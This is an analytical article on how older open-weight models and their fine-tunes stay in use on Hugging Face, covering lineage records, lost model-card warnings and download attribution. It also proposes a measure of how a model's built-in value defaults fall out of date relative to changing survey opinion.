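Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on Hugging Face*, fitted curves to the number of fine-tunes that people make from each base model. They borrowed the formula from research on how scientific papers collect citations:

F(t) = m × (exp[λ × Φ((ln t − μ) / σ)] − 1)

F(t) is the total number of fine-tunes by time t after release, and m is a constant. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The remaining symbols are parameters that differ between models. Immediacy (μ) sets how soon fine-tunes arrive, with lower values meaning sooner. Longevity (σ) sets how spread out they are over time. Relative fitness (λ) sets how many the model eventually attracts.

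Suppose a model has a fitness of 2, a longevity of 1 and an immediacy equal to the logarithm of 120 days. By the formula, it will have 27 per cent of its eventual fine-tunes after 120 days, 73 per cent after a year and 97 per cent after three years. If its longevity is 2 instead, it will have only 73 per cent after three years, and people will go on fine-tuning it for much longer.

Bhandari and colleagues report that the curve fits most base models well, but it can't show whether old models ever fade. Because Φ never exceeds 1, the formula limits each model's total number of fine-tunes, so new ones must eventually dwindle whatever the parameters. The curve also describes how many descendants people make, not how long they run them. A base model could attract its last fine-tune in 2024 and still have thousands of descendants in use in 2030.

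### Why people keep old models

Small size is the most obvious reason old models stay in circulation. In the October 2025 count, 40 per cent of downloads went to models with fewer than 100 million weights. all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has about 22 million and runs quickly on an ordinary processor, whereas a generative model with 7 billion weights needs 14 gigabytes of memory at the usual precision. For a task like sorting support tickets, the bigger model may be no better and will cost far more. But size doesn't explain why people choose old models over newer small encoders. ModernBERT, for instance, came out in December 2024 as a direct replacement for BERT, yet a year and a half later bert-base-uncased still had 41.8 million downloads a month.

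Defaults also help keep old models in circulation. Programming libraries often choose a model when the programmer doesn't name one. Hugging Face's Transformers library has long used a DistilBERT fine-tune for sentiment analysis, the same classifier that Intel compressed and Cloudflare sells. Chroma, a popular database for embeddings, uses all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Tutorials have a similar effect, because people copy the example and keep its model. Library maintainers have good reason to keep a default, since changing it would alter the output of every program that relies on it, often without the programmer's knowledge. The community article found a hint of Transformers' influence in the October figures, where the kinds of model the library supports seemed to get more downloads.

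A model's popularity is also weak evidence that anyone prefers it, since many of its users may have just used the default and never compared it with another model.

Embedding models are also hard to replace because a company that switches to a new one has to encode all its documents again. A search engine encodes its documents once, stores the resulting lists of numbers, and compares them with the encoding of each new query. The comparison works only if the same model encoded both. Another model may produce lists of the same length, but the numbers will mean something else, and the search results will be close to random.

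Re-encoding text with a new embedding model often costs little. A machine that encodes 1,000 passages a second can get through 10 million in less than three hours and a billion in about twelve days. The rest of the job may be harder. Developers will have set thresholds for the old model, such as the similarity score above which two complaints count as duplicates, and they have to find new values for the new one. Some companies have kept the embeddings but not the original text. Somebody also has to check that the new results are better, even if nobody had complained about the old ones. Generative models are easier to replace because a developer can send the same prompt to a different chatbot the next day, although the answers will need checking and any fine-tune would have to be made again. This is probably one reason why embedding models last longer.

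Finally, researchers need old models for comparison. To show fairly that a new training method beats results from 2020, they have to try it on the checkpoint that people used in 2020. Some models exist mainly for research. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, made the Pythia models in 2023 for studying how language models learn. By May 2026, the version with 160 million weights had 13.4 million downloads and was eighth among the generative models with fewer than a billion weights in Lambert and Brand's list.

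How worrying a model's ageing values are depends on which of these reasons keeps it in use. A researcher who uses BERT as a baseline isn't applying its assumptions to anybody, and may be studying what is wrong with them. But when a company searches a stored index of job applications built with an old model, the model affects which applicants get seen, and the company has a practical reason not to replace it.

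## How descent between models is recorded

Fine-tunes of old text encoders get about as many downloads as the encoders themselves, so counting only the originals misses about half the total. Counting the rest requires knowing which model each fine-tune came from. Hugging Face records this, but it relies on uploaders to enter the information, and many enter nothing. The record is enough to see roughly how the big families are structured, but often not enough to trace a particular model back to its root.

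### The base_model tag

A model card can open with a block of structured entries, such as licence, language and task. The uploader names the model's parent in the base_model entry. The hub turns the name into a tag that also gives the type of derivation, so a fine-tune of BERT gets a tag that begins "base_model:finetune:" and ends with BERT's name. A researcher can collect these tags for the whole hub with a short program.

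Declaring a parent model is optional. librarian-bots' *Base model explorer*, a Hugging Face app that looks up a model's declared children, lists 334,360 models with a declared parent and 554,623 without, so 37.61 per cent declare one. The app still showed these figures in May 2026, but they must be much older, because they total about 889,000 models and the hub had more than twice as many by the middle of 2025. The percentage may have changed since.

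Some of the other 62 per cent have no parent to declare because they were trained from scratch, as BERT was. The share of derivatives that declare a parent is therefore higher than 37.61 per cent, but the tags can't show how much higher, because an undeclared fine-tune looks the same as a model trained from scratch.

The running example has such a gap, because uploaders declare the parent in the card and TextAttack's film-review classifier has no card. A person can tell the parent from the classifier's name, bert-base-uncased-SST-2, but a program that reads only tags would treat the classifier as a root and trace its compressed copy back only to TextAttack, not to Google. Old families probably have more of these gaps than new ones, since many of their fine-tunes date from before uploaders routinely named a parent.

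### Trees and networks

Drawing an arrow from each parent model to each of its children produces a graph, a set of points joined by lines. If no model has more than one parent, the graph consists of separate trees, and exactly one path leads from any model back to the root of its tree.

When Laufer and colleagues compared relatives, they left out merges, adapters and quantizations to get trees in which each model has at most one parent. That left 191,072 links between a parent and a fine-tune. They also counted 40,922 chains of grandparent, parent and child. Each model in these trees has at most one grandparent, so 40,922 fine-tunes, or 21 per cent of those with a recorded parent, are at least two steps below a root. Based on a count of four-generation chains, 10,965 fine-tunes (6 per cent) are at least three steps below. A few lineages on the hub run to nearly 40 generations.

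These percentages are shares of models, and the shares of downloads could be quite different. They are also too low, because each missing tag shortens a recorded chain. If uploaders declared a random half of all parents, only a quarter of the three-generation chains would be fully recorded.

Merges turn the trees into a network. Suppose one hobbyist fine-tunes a root to write stories, another fine-tunes the same root to write code, and a third averages the weights of the two models. The merged model has two parents and one root, with two paths between it and the root. If people keep merging pairs of merges, the number of paths can double each time, reaching 1,024 after ten rounds. Some paths may be longer than others, so a model no longer has a definite number of generations between it and its root.

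Laufer and colleagues found merges to be much rarer than other derivatives. They warn that if merging becomes more popular, nearly all the hub's models could end up in one enormous family. Knowing that a model belongs to the same family as BERT would then tell you very little.

The graph also omits some relations that matter for values. Developers often release a model in several sizes, each with its own page and no declared parent. Laufer and colleagues therefore treat Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B as unrelated. But models in one release are usually trained on much the same text, and may share more assumptions with each other than with their distant descendants.

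### Finding a missing parent

Longpre and colleagues paid trained annotators $25 an hour to record models' derivations, architectures and data sources, which the hub's own records often lack. The annotators covered 2,875 models, drawn from the 200 most downloaded in each of 265 weeks. These models accounted for 49.6 per cent of all downloads between June 2020 and August 2025, so missing tags are a manageable problem for questions about use. Annotating the million obscure models by hand is not feasible.

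A program can instead compare the weights, since fine-tuning usually changes them only a little. For two models with the same architecture, it squares the difference between each pair of corresponding weights, adds up the squares and takes the square root to get the distance between the models. A fine-tune will be close to its parent, while two networks trained separately from random starting points will be far apart even if they do the same job equally well.

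Siblings, models fine-tuned from the same parent, are usually further from each other than from that parent. Suppose two people fine-tune BERT on unrelated data and each moves the weights a distance of 1. In a space with 110 million dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so by Pythagoras's theorem the siblings are about 1.4 apart. A program that links each model to its nearest relative will therefore tend to link children to parents. It will make more mistakes when two people fine-tune on similar data, because their changes point in similar directions and the siblings are closer together.

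The distance between two models is the same in either direction, so it doesn't show which came first. The order is easy to settle for quantizations, because rounding the original produces the copy and the original can't be recovered from the copy. The clues are weaker for fine-tunes. Upload dates help, but people sometimes upload old models late. Laufer and colleagues mention a finding that models with larger weights tend to be higher up the family tree, but this tendency isn't enough to settle a dispute about two particular models.

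Comparing weights should be better at showing that two models are related than at showing which is the parent. Knowing that a model is related to an old one is often enough to raise the concern that it carries outdated values. For example, a model whose weights closely match those of any known BERT descendant belongs to BERT's family, whichever of the two came first. The method fails when someone trains a new network to imitate an old model's outputs, because the two may share no weights.

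Scale is another difficulty. The 1.86 million models that Laufer and colleagues studied form 1.7 trillion possible pairs, although a program can skip pairs with different architectures. They credit Horwitz and colleagues with proposing an "atlas" of all the models on the hub, drawing the graphs for some families, and releasing a dataset of 1.1 million models. A researcher could test any recovery method by hiding known tags and checking how many the method restores. This test would probably overstate the method's accuracy, because uploaders who declare a parent are more likely to have made the model in a standard way.

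### Family resemblance in the records

Laufer and colleagues wanted to know whether related models resemble each other as related animals do. They gathered the structured entries for all 1.86 million models through Hugging Face's programming interface, then fetched the cards one by one. This text served as the models' DNA. They turned each model's entries into a list of numbers, one for each term, and gave more weight to terms that few models have. The similarity of two models is the cosine of the angle between their lists, v and w:

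similarity = (v · w) / (|v| × |w|)

The similarity between two models is 0 if they share no terms and 1 if they have the same terms in the same proportions. Suppose BERT has the tags "transformers", "English", "fill-mask" and "bookcorpus". Two of its fine-tunes both have "transformers", "English" and "text-classification", and each has a fourth tag that neither of the other models has. If all tags weigh the same, each fine-tune has a similarity of 0.5 with BERT and 0.75 with its sibling.

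In the real records, members of a family were much more alike than random pairs, and siblings were more alike than parent and child. Distances between weights would lead one to expect the reverse, as would random copying errors, which would make siblings differ more from each other than from their parent. Laufer and colleagues conclude that fine-tuners change the records in similar ways. They got the same general result with three formulas, each applied to both the structured entries and the cards.

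Some of the resemblance between siblings may come from the way the hub stores descent. Two fine-tunes of BERT both have a tag listing BERT as the parent, which BERT itself lacks. If the same training program produced both, they may also share labels it added.

The similarity scores compare descriptions of models. Someone who turns BERT into a sentiment classifier replaces the task tag but may barely change the weights, and two models with identical tags could react quite differently to a sentence about a wheelchair. The scores are therefore not evidence for or against the second premise, that descendants keep their ancestors' defaults. Only tests of the models' behavior could settle that.

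The study also measured how often particular entries change between parent and child. For a licence or a task, a pair scores 1 if the entry changed and 0 if it didn't. For languages, a pair can also score between 0 and 1, because the score is the fraction of all the languages listed that only one of the two models lists. If the parent lists English, French and German and the child lists only English, the pair scores 2/3, or about 0.67.

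The task changed in 23 per cent of cases, usually from a general one, such as filling in missing words, to a specific one, such as classification. Lists of languages tended to shrink towards English alone. An uploader who tags a model as English-only claims fewer languages for it, but the weights may still contain most of what the parent learned from other languages.

The licence changed between parent and derivative in 14.98 per cent of 320,065 inheritances, mostly from restrictive terms to looser ones. The licence for Google's Gemma models, for instance, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, and it forbids certain uses, including sexual chatbots. Its most common replacements are Apache 2.0 and MIT, neither of which restricts how people may use the model. Laufer and colleagues point out that replacing the licence may breach the original agreement.

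People have a stronger legal reason to copy the licence correctly than to copy any other part of the record correctly. If they change the licence in 15 per cent of cases, they probably take less care with a warning that no agreement requires them to repeat.

### What happens to the warnings

Laufer and colleagues found that when a parent model and its child both have model cards, the parent's is about twice as long on average, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters. About 30 per cent of derivatives have a card with the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". The phrase appears in the cards of fine-tunes and adapters but not of merges and quantizations, so it probably comes from fine-tuning software.

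They also found that models in family trees almost always have a card, while models without known relatives often have none. This is largely because uploaders declare a parent in the card. TextAttack's classifier descends from BERT but has no card, so it falls outside the tree, and the statistics don't count it as an undocumented descendant.

A shorter card isn't necessarily worse, because much of a parent's card may consist of test results and instructions that don't apply to the child. Laufer and colleagues measured length and wording, so their figures don't show how many warnings disappear.

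The running example shows how a warning can get lost. BERT's card warns that the model's bias will affect every fine-tuned version, but this warning doesn't appear on the cards for TextAttack's classifier or its compressed copy. Someone who downloads the compressed copy would have to go up two generations to find it, and the record is missing the second link, from the classifier to BERT.

A fine-tuned model starts with all its parent's weights, but its card carries the parent's warnings only if the fine-tuner chooses to include them. If half of all fine-tuners did, a warning on the root model's card would reach half of its children, a quarter of its grandchildren and an eighth of the next generation. The true rate may be higher or lower, but the losses compound with each generation unless someone goes back to the root model's card.

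### Repackaging on a large scale

Outside developers do much of this work, as the Qwen family shows. Hugging Face's summer 2026 analysis, quoted by Constellation Research, found 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. That was 2.6 times the number for all of Meta's releases. Google's models had 82,506.

Many of the derivatives are the same models in another format. The AI Wire reports 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a single-file format for personal computers. Qwen published 54 of these, about one in 530. The official files may well get a disproportionate share of downloads, but almost all the pages where a user might look for a description belong to other publishers.

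Repackagers also get many downloads. Longpre and colleagues found that, among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the account lmstudio-community had the largest share of downloads, at 16.4 per cent. It offers copies of other developers' models converted for the program LM Studio. DeepSeek's own account had 9.6 per cent and Qwen's had 4.6 per cent.

The number of derivatives depends heavily on what people count.

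| Date in 2026 | What the count covers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| March | Models with a Qwen model as their base | over 113,000 |
| March | Repositories tagged with Qwen's name | over 200,000 |
| August | Derivatives, according to Hugging Face | 151,448 |
| August | Derivatives, according to Alibaba | over 300,000 |
| End of November | Derivatives, in a later Hugging Face report | over 170,000 |

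The March figures come from Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas*, Alibaba's claim from Business Standard, and the last figure from 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news report. Alibaba's total is about twice Hugging Face's for the same month, but both may be right. In March there were about 1.8 repositories with Qwen's name for every model with a declared Qwen base. If that ratio still held in August, a count by name would have given about 268,000. Copies on other hubs, such as Alibaba's own ModelScope, could account for the rest of Alibaba's total.

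The number of derivatives credited to each developer also depends on how repackaged models are counted. Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized copies of models and copies prepared for fine-tuning, was the third-largest source of derivatives in the summer analysis, after Qwen and Google. A developer who fine-tunes Unsloth's copy of a Qwen model can correctly name Unsloth's version as the parent. Counting by parent credits that fine-tune to Unsloth, while tracing it back to the root model credits it to Qwen.

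Laufer and colleagues found that the ten largest families grew along S-shaped curves, slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. Qwen showed little sign of levelling off in 2026. It gained 180 to 210 derivatives a day in the first seven months, and the November figure implies at least 170 a day after that. When a family levels off, people have stopped adding models to it, but the existing ones stay on the hub. For families that began before March 2022, the start of the curve is unreliable because the hub gave all earlier models the same creation date.

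### The four dates of a derivative

Suppose somebody uploaded a quantized copy of a 2024 fine-tune to the hub yesterday, in late 2026. The fine-tune's root model came out in 2023, and its training text runs up to 2022.

| Year | Event | Where a user could find the date |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | The root's training text ends | The root's card or paper, if the makers gave it |
| 2023 | The makers release the root | The root's page |
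| 2024 | Somebody fine-tunes the root | The fine-tune's page |
| 2026 | Somebody uploads the quantized copy | The copy's own page |

The page the user is looking at shows only the last date. To find the others, the user has to follow the base_model tags upwards, which works only if none is missing. A list sorted by date will show the file among the newest models, and a download filter based on creation dates will treat it as new for a year.

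2022 is the most important date for norms, because a model can't learn about later changes in attitudes or vocabulary from text written before them. Quantization adds no text, so a later upload date doesn't make the model's assumptions any newer.

Most of the text in a training collection is older than its newest page, so a model whose training text ends in 2022 may reflect 2015 usage on subjects that people wrote about more at that time.

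The later dates matter where somebody added new examples. The 2024 fine-tune could have updated the model on whatever its new data covered, but that data may be older than the fine-tune. TextAttack made its classifier around 2020 from SST-2, a dataset published in 2013, so the fine-tuning exposed BERT to older text than it had already seen. If the root is a chatbot, its makers will also have trained it on answers that people wrote or rated, perhaps in 2023. Those ratings may affect its value judgements more than the web pages do. A full description would date each set of training data, including those used to train each parent of a merge.

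Training-data cutoff dates may be getting harder to find. Longpre and colleagues report that models with available training data fell from 79.3 per cent of downloads in 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025. A developer can state the cutoff date without releasing the data, but outsiders then cannot check it.

### Crediting downloads to the root

A download of a derivative can count for the derivative or for the model it was built on. Longpre and colleagues call the second method Recursive Model Attribution and consider both valid. The choice of method can reverse a ranking of models. For example, an invented hub has five models and 85 million downloads a month. Elm is an encoder from 2019, and Oak is a language model from 2025.

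| Model | Made from | Own downloads (millions) | Credited to roots (millions) | Credited to roots, with one tag missing (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | nothing | 30 | 35 | 35 |
| Elm | nothing | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| Elm-reviews | Elm | 18 | – | 30 |
| Elm-reviews-int8 | Elm-reviews | 12 | – | – |
| Oak-chat | Oak | 5 | – | – |

When only each model's own downloads are counted, Oak leads and Elm has 24 per cent of the total. When downloads are credited to the roots, Elm leads with 59 per cent. In the last column, the uploader of Elm-reviews didn't declare a parent, so the method treats Elm-reviews as a root and credits it with 30 million downloads that belong to Elm. Oak then leads again. A single blank entry on a popular model can therefore hide most of the downloads that trace back to an old root, and TextAttack's classifier has this kind of gap.

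Crediting downloads to root models requires a further rule for merges. If a merge combines two models with different roots and each root gets full credit for the merge's downloads, the hub's total will exceed the actual number of downloads. Splitting the credit equally avoids this, but it assumes that each parent contributed equally to the merged model.

Longpre and colleagues combine root credit with the one-year filter in their graphs of developers' shares. If the filter goes by the age of the downloaded model, a download of a quantized BERT uploaded last month counts for Google, but a download of BERT itself doesn't. For studying ageing values, it would make more sense to credit the root and leave out the filter.

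Even then, the 59 per cent would measure descent from the 2019 model, and would reflect how far that model's assumptions had spread only if they had survived the fine-tuning and compression.

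## What a normative default is and when it is out of date

An old model's assumptions may have been ordinary when it was trained and become objectionable since, or they may have been just as objectionable at the time. People who worry about ageing values often give examples without saying which they mean. The first problem requires someone to keep updating the model, while the second should have been addressed in its original design.

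### What counts as a default

A normative default is a regularity in a model's output that settles a question the input leaves open, where people who agree on all the facts could still disagree about the answer.

For example, Tijmen's *age gender race prediction* estimates a person's age, gender and race from a photograph of their face. The gender model has two classes, so it assigns every face to one of them, however the person would describe themselves. The race model has seven classes, but the program also reports race under a second scheme, which appears to have four. One face in the documentation is labelled "Latino_Hispanic" under the first scheme and "Hispanic" under the second. Somebody had to choose each list of races, because a photograph doesn't determine how many there are.

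Defaults sit in different parts of a system, and some are much easier to change than others.

| Carrier | What sets it | Example | How to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label set | The people who designed the dataset | Two genders | Relabel the data and retrain |
| Decision threshold | Sample code or the operator | Block an image that scores above 50 per cent | Edit one number |
| Learned association | Patterns in the training data | "Nurse" is likelier after "woman" | Train further, with uncertain results |
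| Preferred wording | Training text and human raters | "He" for an unnamed doctor | Ask for other wording, if the model takes instructions |
| Refusals and opinions | Answers that people wrote or rated | A chatbot declines to explain abortion pills | Rephrase the request or train further |

Thresholds are the easiest normative defaults to overlook. The sample code in Falconsai's *Fine-Tuned Vision Transformer (ViT) for NSFW Image Classification*, the model card for a filter that detects explicit images, picks whichever of two labels scores higher, which sets the threshold at 50 per cent. A programmer who copies the code adopts that threshold without having thought about it, though a primary school might prefer to block anything that scores above 20 per cent and a medical archive only what scores above 95.

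Chat models' opinions can be too inconsistent to count as defaults. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, put groups of related questions to several models and counted how often the answers fell on the same side. On atheism and democracy, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo was only 50 per cent consistent, while the other models were fully consistent. A model whose answer flips when the question changes slightly has no settled default on that subject, and a tester has to ask more than once to find this out.

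### Outdated facts and plain mistakes

A model that still names Angela Merkel as Germany's chancellor is out of date, but her successor's name is a matter of record and doesn't depend on anyone's values. Weights from 2021 contain many such outdated facts. An operator can often correct them by adding current information to the input, and people rarely dispute what the correction should be.

Plain mistakes are a separate case. The developer dima806 trained *fairface_age_image_detection*, from about December 2024, to sort faces into nine age bands, using FairFace, a collection of face photographs labelled by age, gender and race. By dima806's own figures, the model is right about 59 per cent of the time, and it put only 20 of the 111 people over 70 in its test set in the right band. Labelling a 75-year-old woman as 55 is wrong by anyone's standards, in any year. The bands divide middle-aged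 people by decade but group everyone over 70 together, which is a choice, though few people would call it a moral question.

So this model's main failing is inaccuracy, which more and better photographs might fix. But even a perfectly accurate version of Tijmen's program would still have two gender classes. People disputed that list before anyone trained the model and still do, so it is contested rather than out of date.

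### A formula for staleness

Normative staleness is the part of the gap between a model's defaults and a community's norms that arose after the model was made:

S = d(D, N now) − d(D, N at release)

D stands for the model's defaults on some set of questions, and N for a named community's norms on the same questions, measured today and at the time of release. The distance d between the two is 0 if they match. The staleness S is the distance today minus the distance at release, so bias present from the start cancels out. The weights don't change, so D is the same in both terms and any staleness comes from changes in the norms. This reference introduces the formula, which is not an established measure.

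Survey answers can be used to measure d. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) uses the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for the order of the answers, so a move from "very good" to "very bad" counts for more than a move to "fairly good". For each option, one calculates the share of people in each distribution who chose that option or any before it, then finds the gap between the two shares. Adding up the gaps and dividing by the number of options minus one gives a distance between 0 and 1.

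One of their examples is a survey question in Bangladesh about whether army rule is a good or bad way to govern the country. The table below combines real survey results with four imaginary models. In this scenario, all four models came out in 1996, nobody has altered them since, and "now" is 2018.

| Source of the answers | Very good (%) | Fairly good (%) | Fairly bad (%) | Very bad (%) | Distance from 1996 | Distance from 2018 | S |
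|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, 1996 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 23.1 | 70.1 | 0 | 0.252 | – |
| Survey, 2018 | 13.1 | 25.9 | 22.2 | 38.9 | 0.252 | 0 | – |
| Model close to 1996 opinion | 2 | 8 | 25 | 65 | 0.031 | 0.221 | 0.190 |
| Model halfway between | 7 | 16 | 22.5 | 54.5 | 0.126 | 0.126 | 0 |
| Model favourable to army rule | 25 | 35 | 20 | 20 | 0.424 | 0.172 | −0.252 |
| Model that always answers "very bad" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0.126 | 0.378 | 0.252 |

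For the model close to 1996 opinion, the running totals are 2, 10 and 35 per cent, against 1.0, 6.8 and 29.9 per cent in the 1996 survey. The gaps of 1.0, 3.2 and 5.1 points average 3.1 points, or 0.031. The same calculation for 2018 gives 0.221. The model was nearly right at release and is now well off, so almost all of its present gap is due to staleness.

S is zero for the halfway model, even though opinion has moved a long way and the model was never accurate. The model favourable to army rule was far from public opinion in 1996, but opinion had moved much closer to it by 2018, so its staleness is negative.

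The model that always answers "very bad" matches the most common answer in both years, so a tester who checked only that would find no staleness, while the Wasserstein distance gives 0.252. In real opinion data, Saha and colleagues found that the most common answer stayed the same in 68.2 per cent of the cases where the distribution had shifted. A figure for S therefore means little without the distance measure used to calculate it.

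With a distance of this kind, staleness cannot exceed the distance the norms have moved, here 0.252. That limit is often low. Saha and colleagues compiled 10,360 pairs of surveys, each with the same question in the same country at an earlier and a later date. In 79 per cent of the pairs, opinion moved by less than 0.10, which is also the margin within which they count a model's prediction as accurate. On most of these questions, then, a model that matched the older survey perfectly would still count as accurate against the newer one. Long-running surveys may understate the problem, though, because they keep questions whose wording still makes sense decades later and don't include questions such as whether "queer" is an insult.

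For a descendant, the count should start from the release of the last training that affected the default, not from the latest upload. If some assumptions in TextAttack's film reviews were already out of date before the fine-tuning, they were part of the gap at release, so the formula doesn't count them as ageing. An operator who only wants to know whether a model suits today's users should look at the whole present gap, d(D, N now).

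### Whose norms?

Approval of army rule in Bangladesh rose between 1996 and 2018, so an out-of-date model would reject army rule more firmly than a current one, and most supporters of democracy would prefer the older model. Anyone who calls a model's values out of date seems to assume that everybody's norms move the same way and that newer norms are better, and these figures cast doubt on both assumptions.

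Staleness here describes a model relative to a named community, without judging which of them is right. The same checkpoint can be stale for one country, current for another and ahead of a third. Country averages also hide disagreement, as Saha and colleagues acknowledge, so a filter could be out of date for young people in a city but still match their grandparents' standards. The measure is mainly useful to an operator who has assumed that a model shares its users' standards and wants to check whether it still does.

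Norms can also reverse. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tracked 40 countries over two decades using the World Values Survey, which repeats the same questions internationally every few years. They placed each country on two axes, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from a concern with physical and economic security to "self-expression", which includes tolerance and gender equality. Only ten countries moved in a clear direction. Six reversed course (India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe), four hardly moved, and the data were inconclusive for the other twenty. In a country that reverses, an unchanged model can become out of date and then current again.

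### Are the familiar examples stale?

Falconsai uploaded its image filter on 13 October 2023, according to the commit history of *nsfw_image_detection* (2023). The filter sorts images into "normal" and "nsfw" (not safe for work), and Falconsai trained it on about 80,000 images of its own. The model card doesn't define "nsfw" or say who labelled the images. Replicate, a site that runs models for paying customers, lists 154.8 million runs of the filter. Unlike a download, each run is an actual use of the model.

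The card reports an accuracy of 98.04 per cent. The test's running time and speed imply a test set of about 16,000 images, so the filter disagreed with the labels on roughly 314. The accuracy measures agreement with labels that unknown people assigned by an unknown rule. A user can't learn from it how the filter treats breastfeeding, a nude by Titian or a topless beach, on which opinion differed widely in 2023 and still does. The default is therefore contested. To find out whether it is also out of date, a researcher would need verdicts on the same images from a panel in 2023 and a panel today. Today's panel would be easy to arrange, but it is too late to collect verdicts from 2023.

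The standard behind toxicity classifiers, which flag abusive comments, is more explicit. Hanu's *Detoxify* describes a fine-tune of bert-base-uncased trained on Wikipedia comments released for a 2018 competition. Up to ten people rated each comment, with instructions to call it toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to be somewhat likely to make a reader leave the discussion. In principle, new raters could judge the same comments to measure how far this norm has moved.

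The best-known fault of such classifiers, however, is that they treat the names of groups as insults. *How well can we detoxify comments online?*, from Unitary, the company behind Detoxify, notes that in 2017 a toxicity detector from Google's parent company scored "I am a gay black woman" as 87 per cent toxic. The fault persists in some newer models. The developer of *toxic comment moderator* tried 1,400 harmless sentences about 25 groups on a model trained on data from the same series of competitions. It flagged twelve, all about gay, lesbian or transgender people. "The new manager is Gay" scored 0.818, while the same sentence with "Muslim" scored 0.007.

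The raters probably did not think "gay" was abusive in itself. Abusive comments in the data mention gay people disproportionately often, so the classifier learned to treat the word as a sign of abuse. Its scores were therefore biased from the start and did not reflect the views of the people who had labelled its data. Users were already complaining in 2017.

A model's treatment of reclaimed words is a better candidate for a default that has gone out of date. The card for another model, *toxic comment classifier*, lists reclaimed language and discussions of abuse among its likely false alarms. If a community accepted a word more readily in 2026 than in 2018, the added gap between the model's judgement and the community's would be staleness in the strict sense. Measuring it would require ratings of the same sentences from both years.

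The DistilBERT sentiment classifier, which Cloudflare sells in compressed form, has a similar fault. Hugging Face's model card, *DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2*, gives the classifier's scores for the sentence "This film was filmed in" followed by a country. The probability that the sentence is positive is 0.89 with France and 0.08 with Afghanistan. The file list in Hugging Face's *distilbert-base-uncased-finetuned-sst-2-english* (2019) dates the main weights to January 2020 and the first mention of bias on the card to March 2022. People learned about the problem in those two years, but the classifier was wrong from the start because the sentence about Afghanistan was always neutral.

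One shouldn't read too much of a worldview into these scores either. Language Log's *Annals of AI bias* (2023) tried the same classifier on food. In the comments, the post's author, Mark Liberman, reported that Polish food, Cantonese food and barbecue came out almost entirely negative, while a reader found that Indian food was 86 per cent positive. "Let's go eat babies" scored 97 per cent positive. As the post points out, sentiment analysis is supposed to show what the writer feels, and someone planning to go out for barbecue isn't expressing a negative feeling. Some of the pattern may well be prejudice absorbed from text, but some of it is noise.

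BERT's guesses about jobs are the hardest to classify. The lists given earlier came from past-tense sentences, such as "The man worked as a". With the present-tense sentences in Hugging Face's course, lawyer and doctor join the man's list. Teacher replaces cook on the woman's list, which still includes prostitute, now in fifth place. So even the first step, measuring D, depends on details of wording.

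Part of the complaint is factual. Prostitution was nowhere near the fifth most common job for women in 2018, so that guess was already wrong when BERT came out. Other guesses are closer to the truth, since most nurses are women, and the dispute there is about what a model should do. Some developers want it to reflect the text it learned from, while others think software that sorts people's applications should ignore the pattern even where it is accurate. People already disagreed about this in 2018. Opinion may have shifted since then, which would make the guesses somewhat more out of date, but showing that would require a survey from around 2018 about sentences like these.

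So none of these models is a clear case of ageing. They are good evidence that old models contain objectionable defaults, but not that those defaults were once acceptable.

### Models that only produce scores

An embedding model such as all-MiniLM-L6-v2 only outputs numbers for another program to compare. It doesn't answer questions or assign labels, so it seems to have no normative default that could go out of date.

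The model can rank people just by comparing numbers, without needing an opinion. Suppose a recruiter searches stored CVs for "physician with management experience" and reads the top twenty. Two CVs are identical, except that one applicant plays in a women's football team. The model gives them similarity scores of 0.62 and 0.60. If thirty other CVs fall between those scores, the first could rank 15th and the second 46th, so the recruiter would never open the second.

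The football example is invented, but similar associations are well documented in older systems. Google's *text embedding models contain bias* (2018) cites a finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues about word2vec, an early embedding trained on news articles. Word2vec gave each word a fixed list of numbers, and the difference between the lists for "man" and "woman" was similar to the difference between those for "physician" and "registered nurse", or "shopkeeper" and "housewife". Newer models encode whole sentences, so the finding doesn't necessarily apply to all-MiniLM-L6-v2.

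The formula still works for embeddings if D is a difference in rank. For the two CVs, the norm is presumably that the football team should make no difference. Most employers would have accepted that in 2018, as they would now, so a gap between the CVs is bias from the start. A search for "queer" could show ageing if the model ranks insults above support groups and fewer people would now expect that. Part of the default also comes from the operator, who decided that the recruiter should see only twenty names.

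### Models compared with dated surveys

The familiar examples don't separate ageing from older bias, but comparisons with dated surveys might. Saha and colleagues used two international survey programmes covering 72 countries between 1985 and 2022. They asked six language models, including three open-weight ones from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, to predict what percentage of a country's people would choose each answer. Each model made one prediction with no year in the question, one for an older year and one for a newer year.

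When the question named no year, the models' answers were closest to the newest survey in only 46 to 48 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Naming a year made little difference. Where opinion had clearly shifted, a model's predictions for the earlier and later years were both closer to the same year's survey 80 to 87 per cent of the time. Attitudes to abortion in Canada, for example, changed markedly between 1999 and 2022, but Llama-3.3-70B gave similar figures for both years.

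Daryani and colleagues gave four models from 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, a similar task and placed the answers on their map of values. When the question gave no year, the models put countries fairly close to their latest surveyed position. But the survey that best matched each answer was on average 4.5 years older than the latest one for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 7.0 years older for Claude. In the ten countries that had moved in a clear direction, the models reproduced between 45 and 68 per cent of the change.

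These lags are less conclusive than they look, because random errors alone would produce an average lag above zero. A model's answer can match the latest survey or an earlier one, but not a later one. Saha and colleagues' figure of 46 to 48 per cent has a similar weakness. Chance alone would pick the newest of three surveys a third of the time, and where opinion has hardly changed, the closest year means very little.

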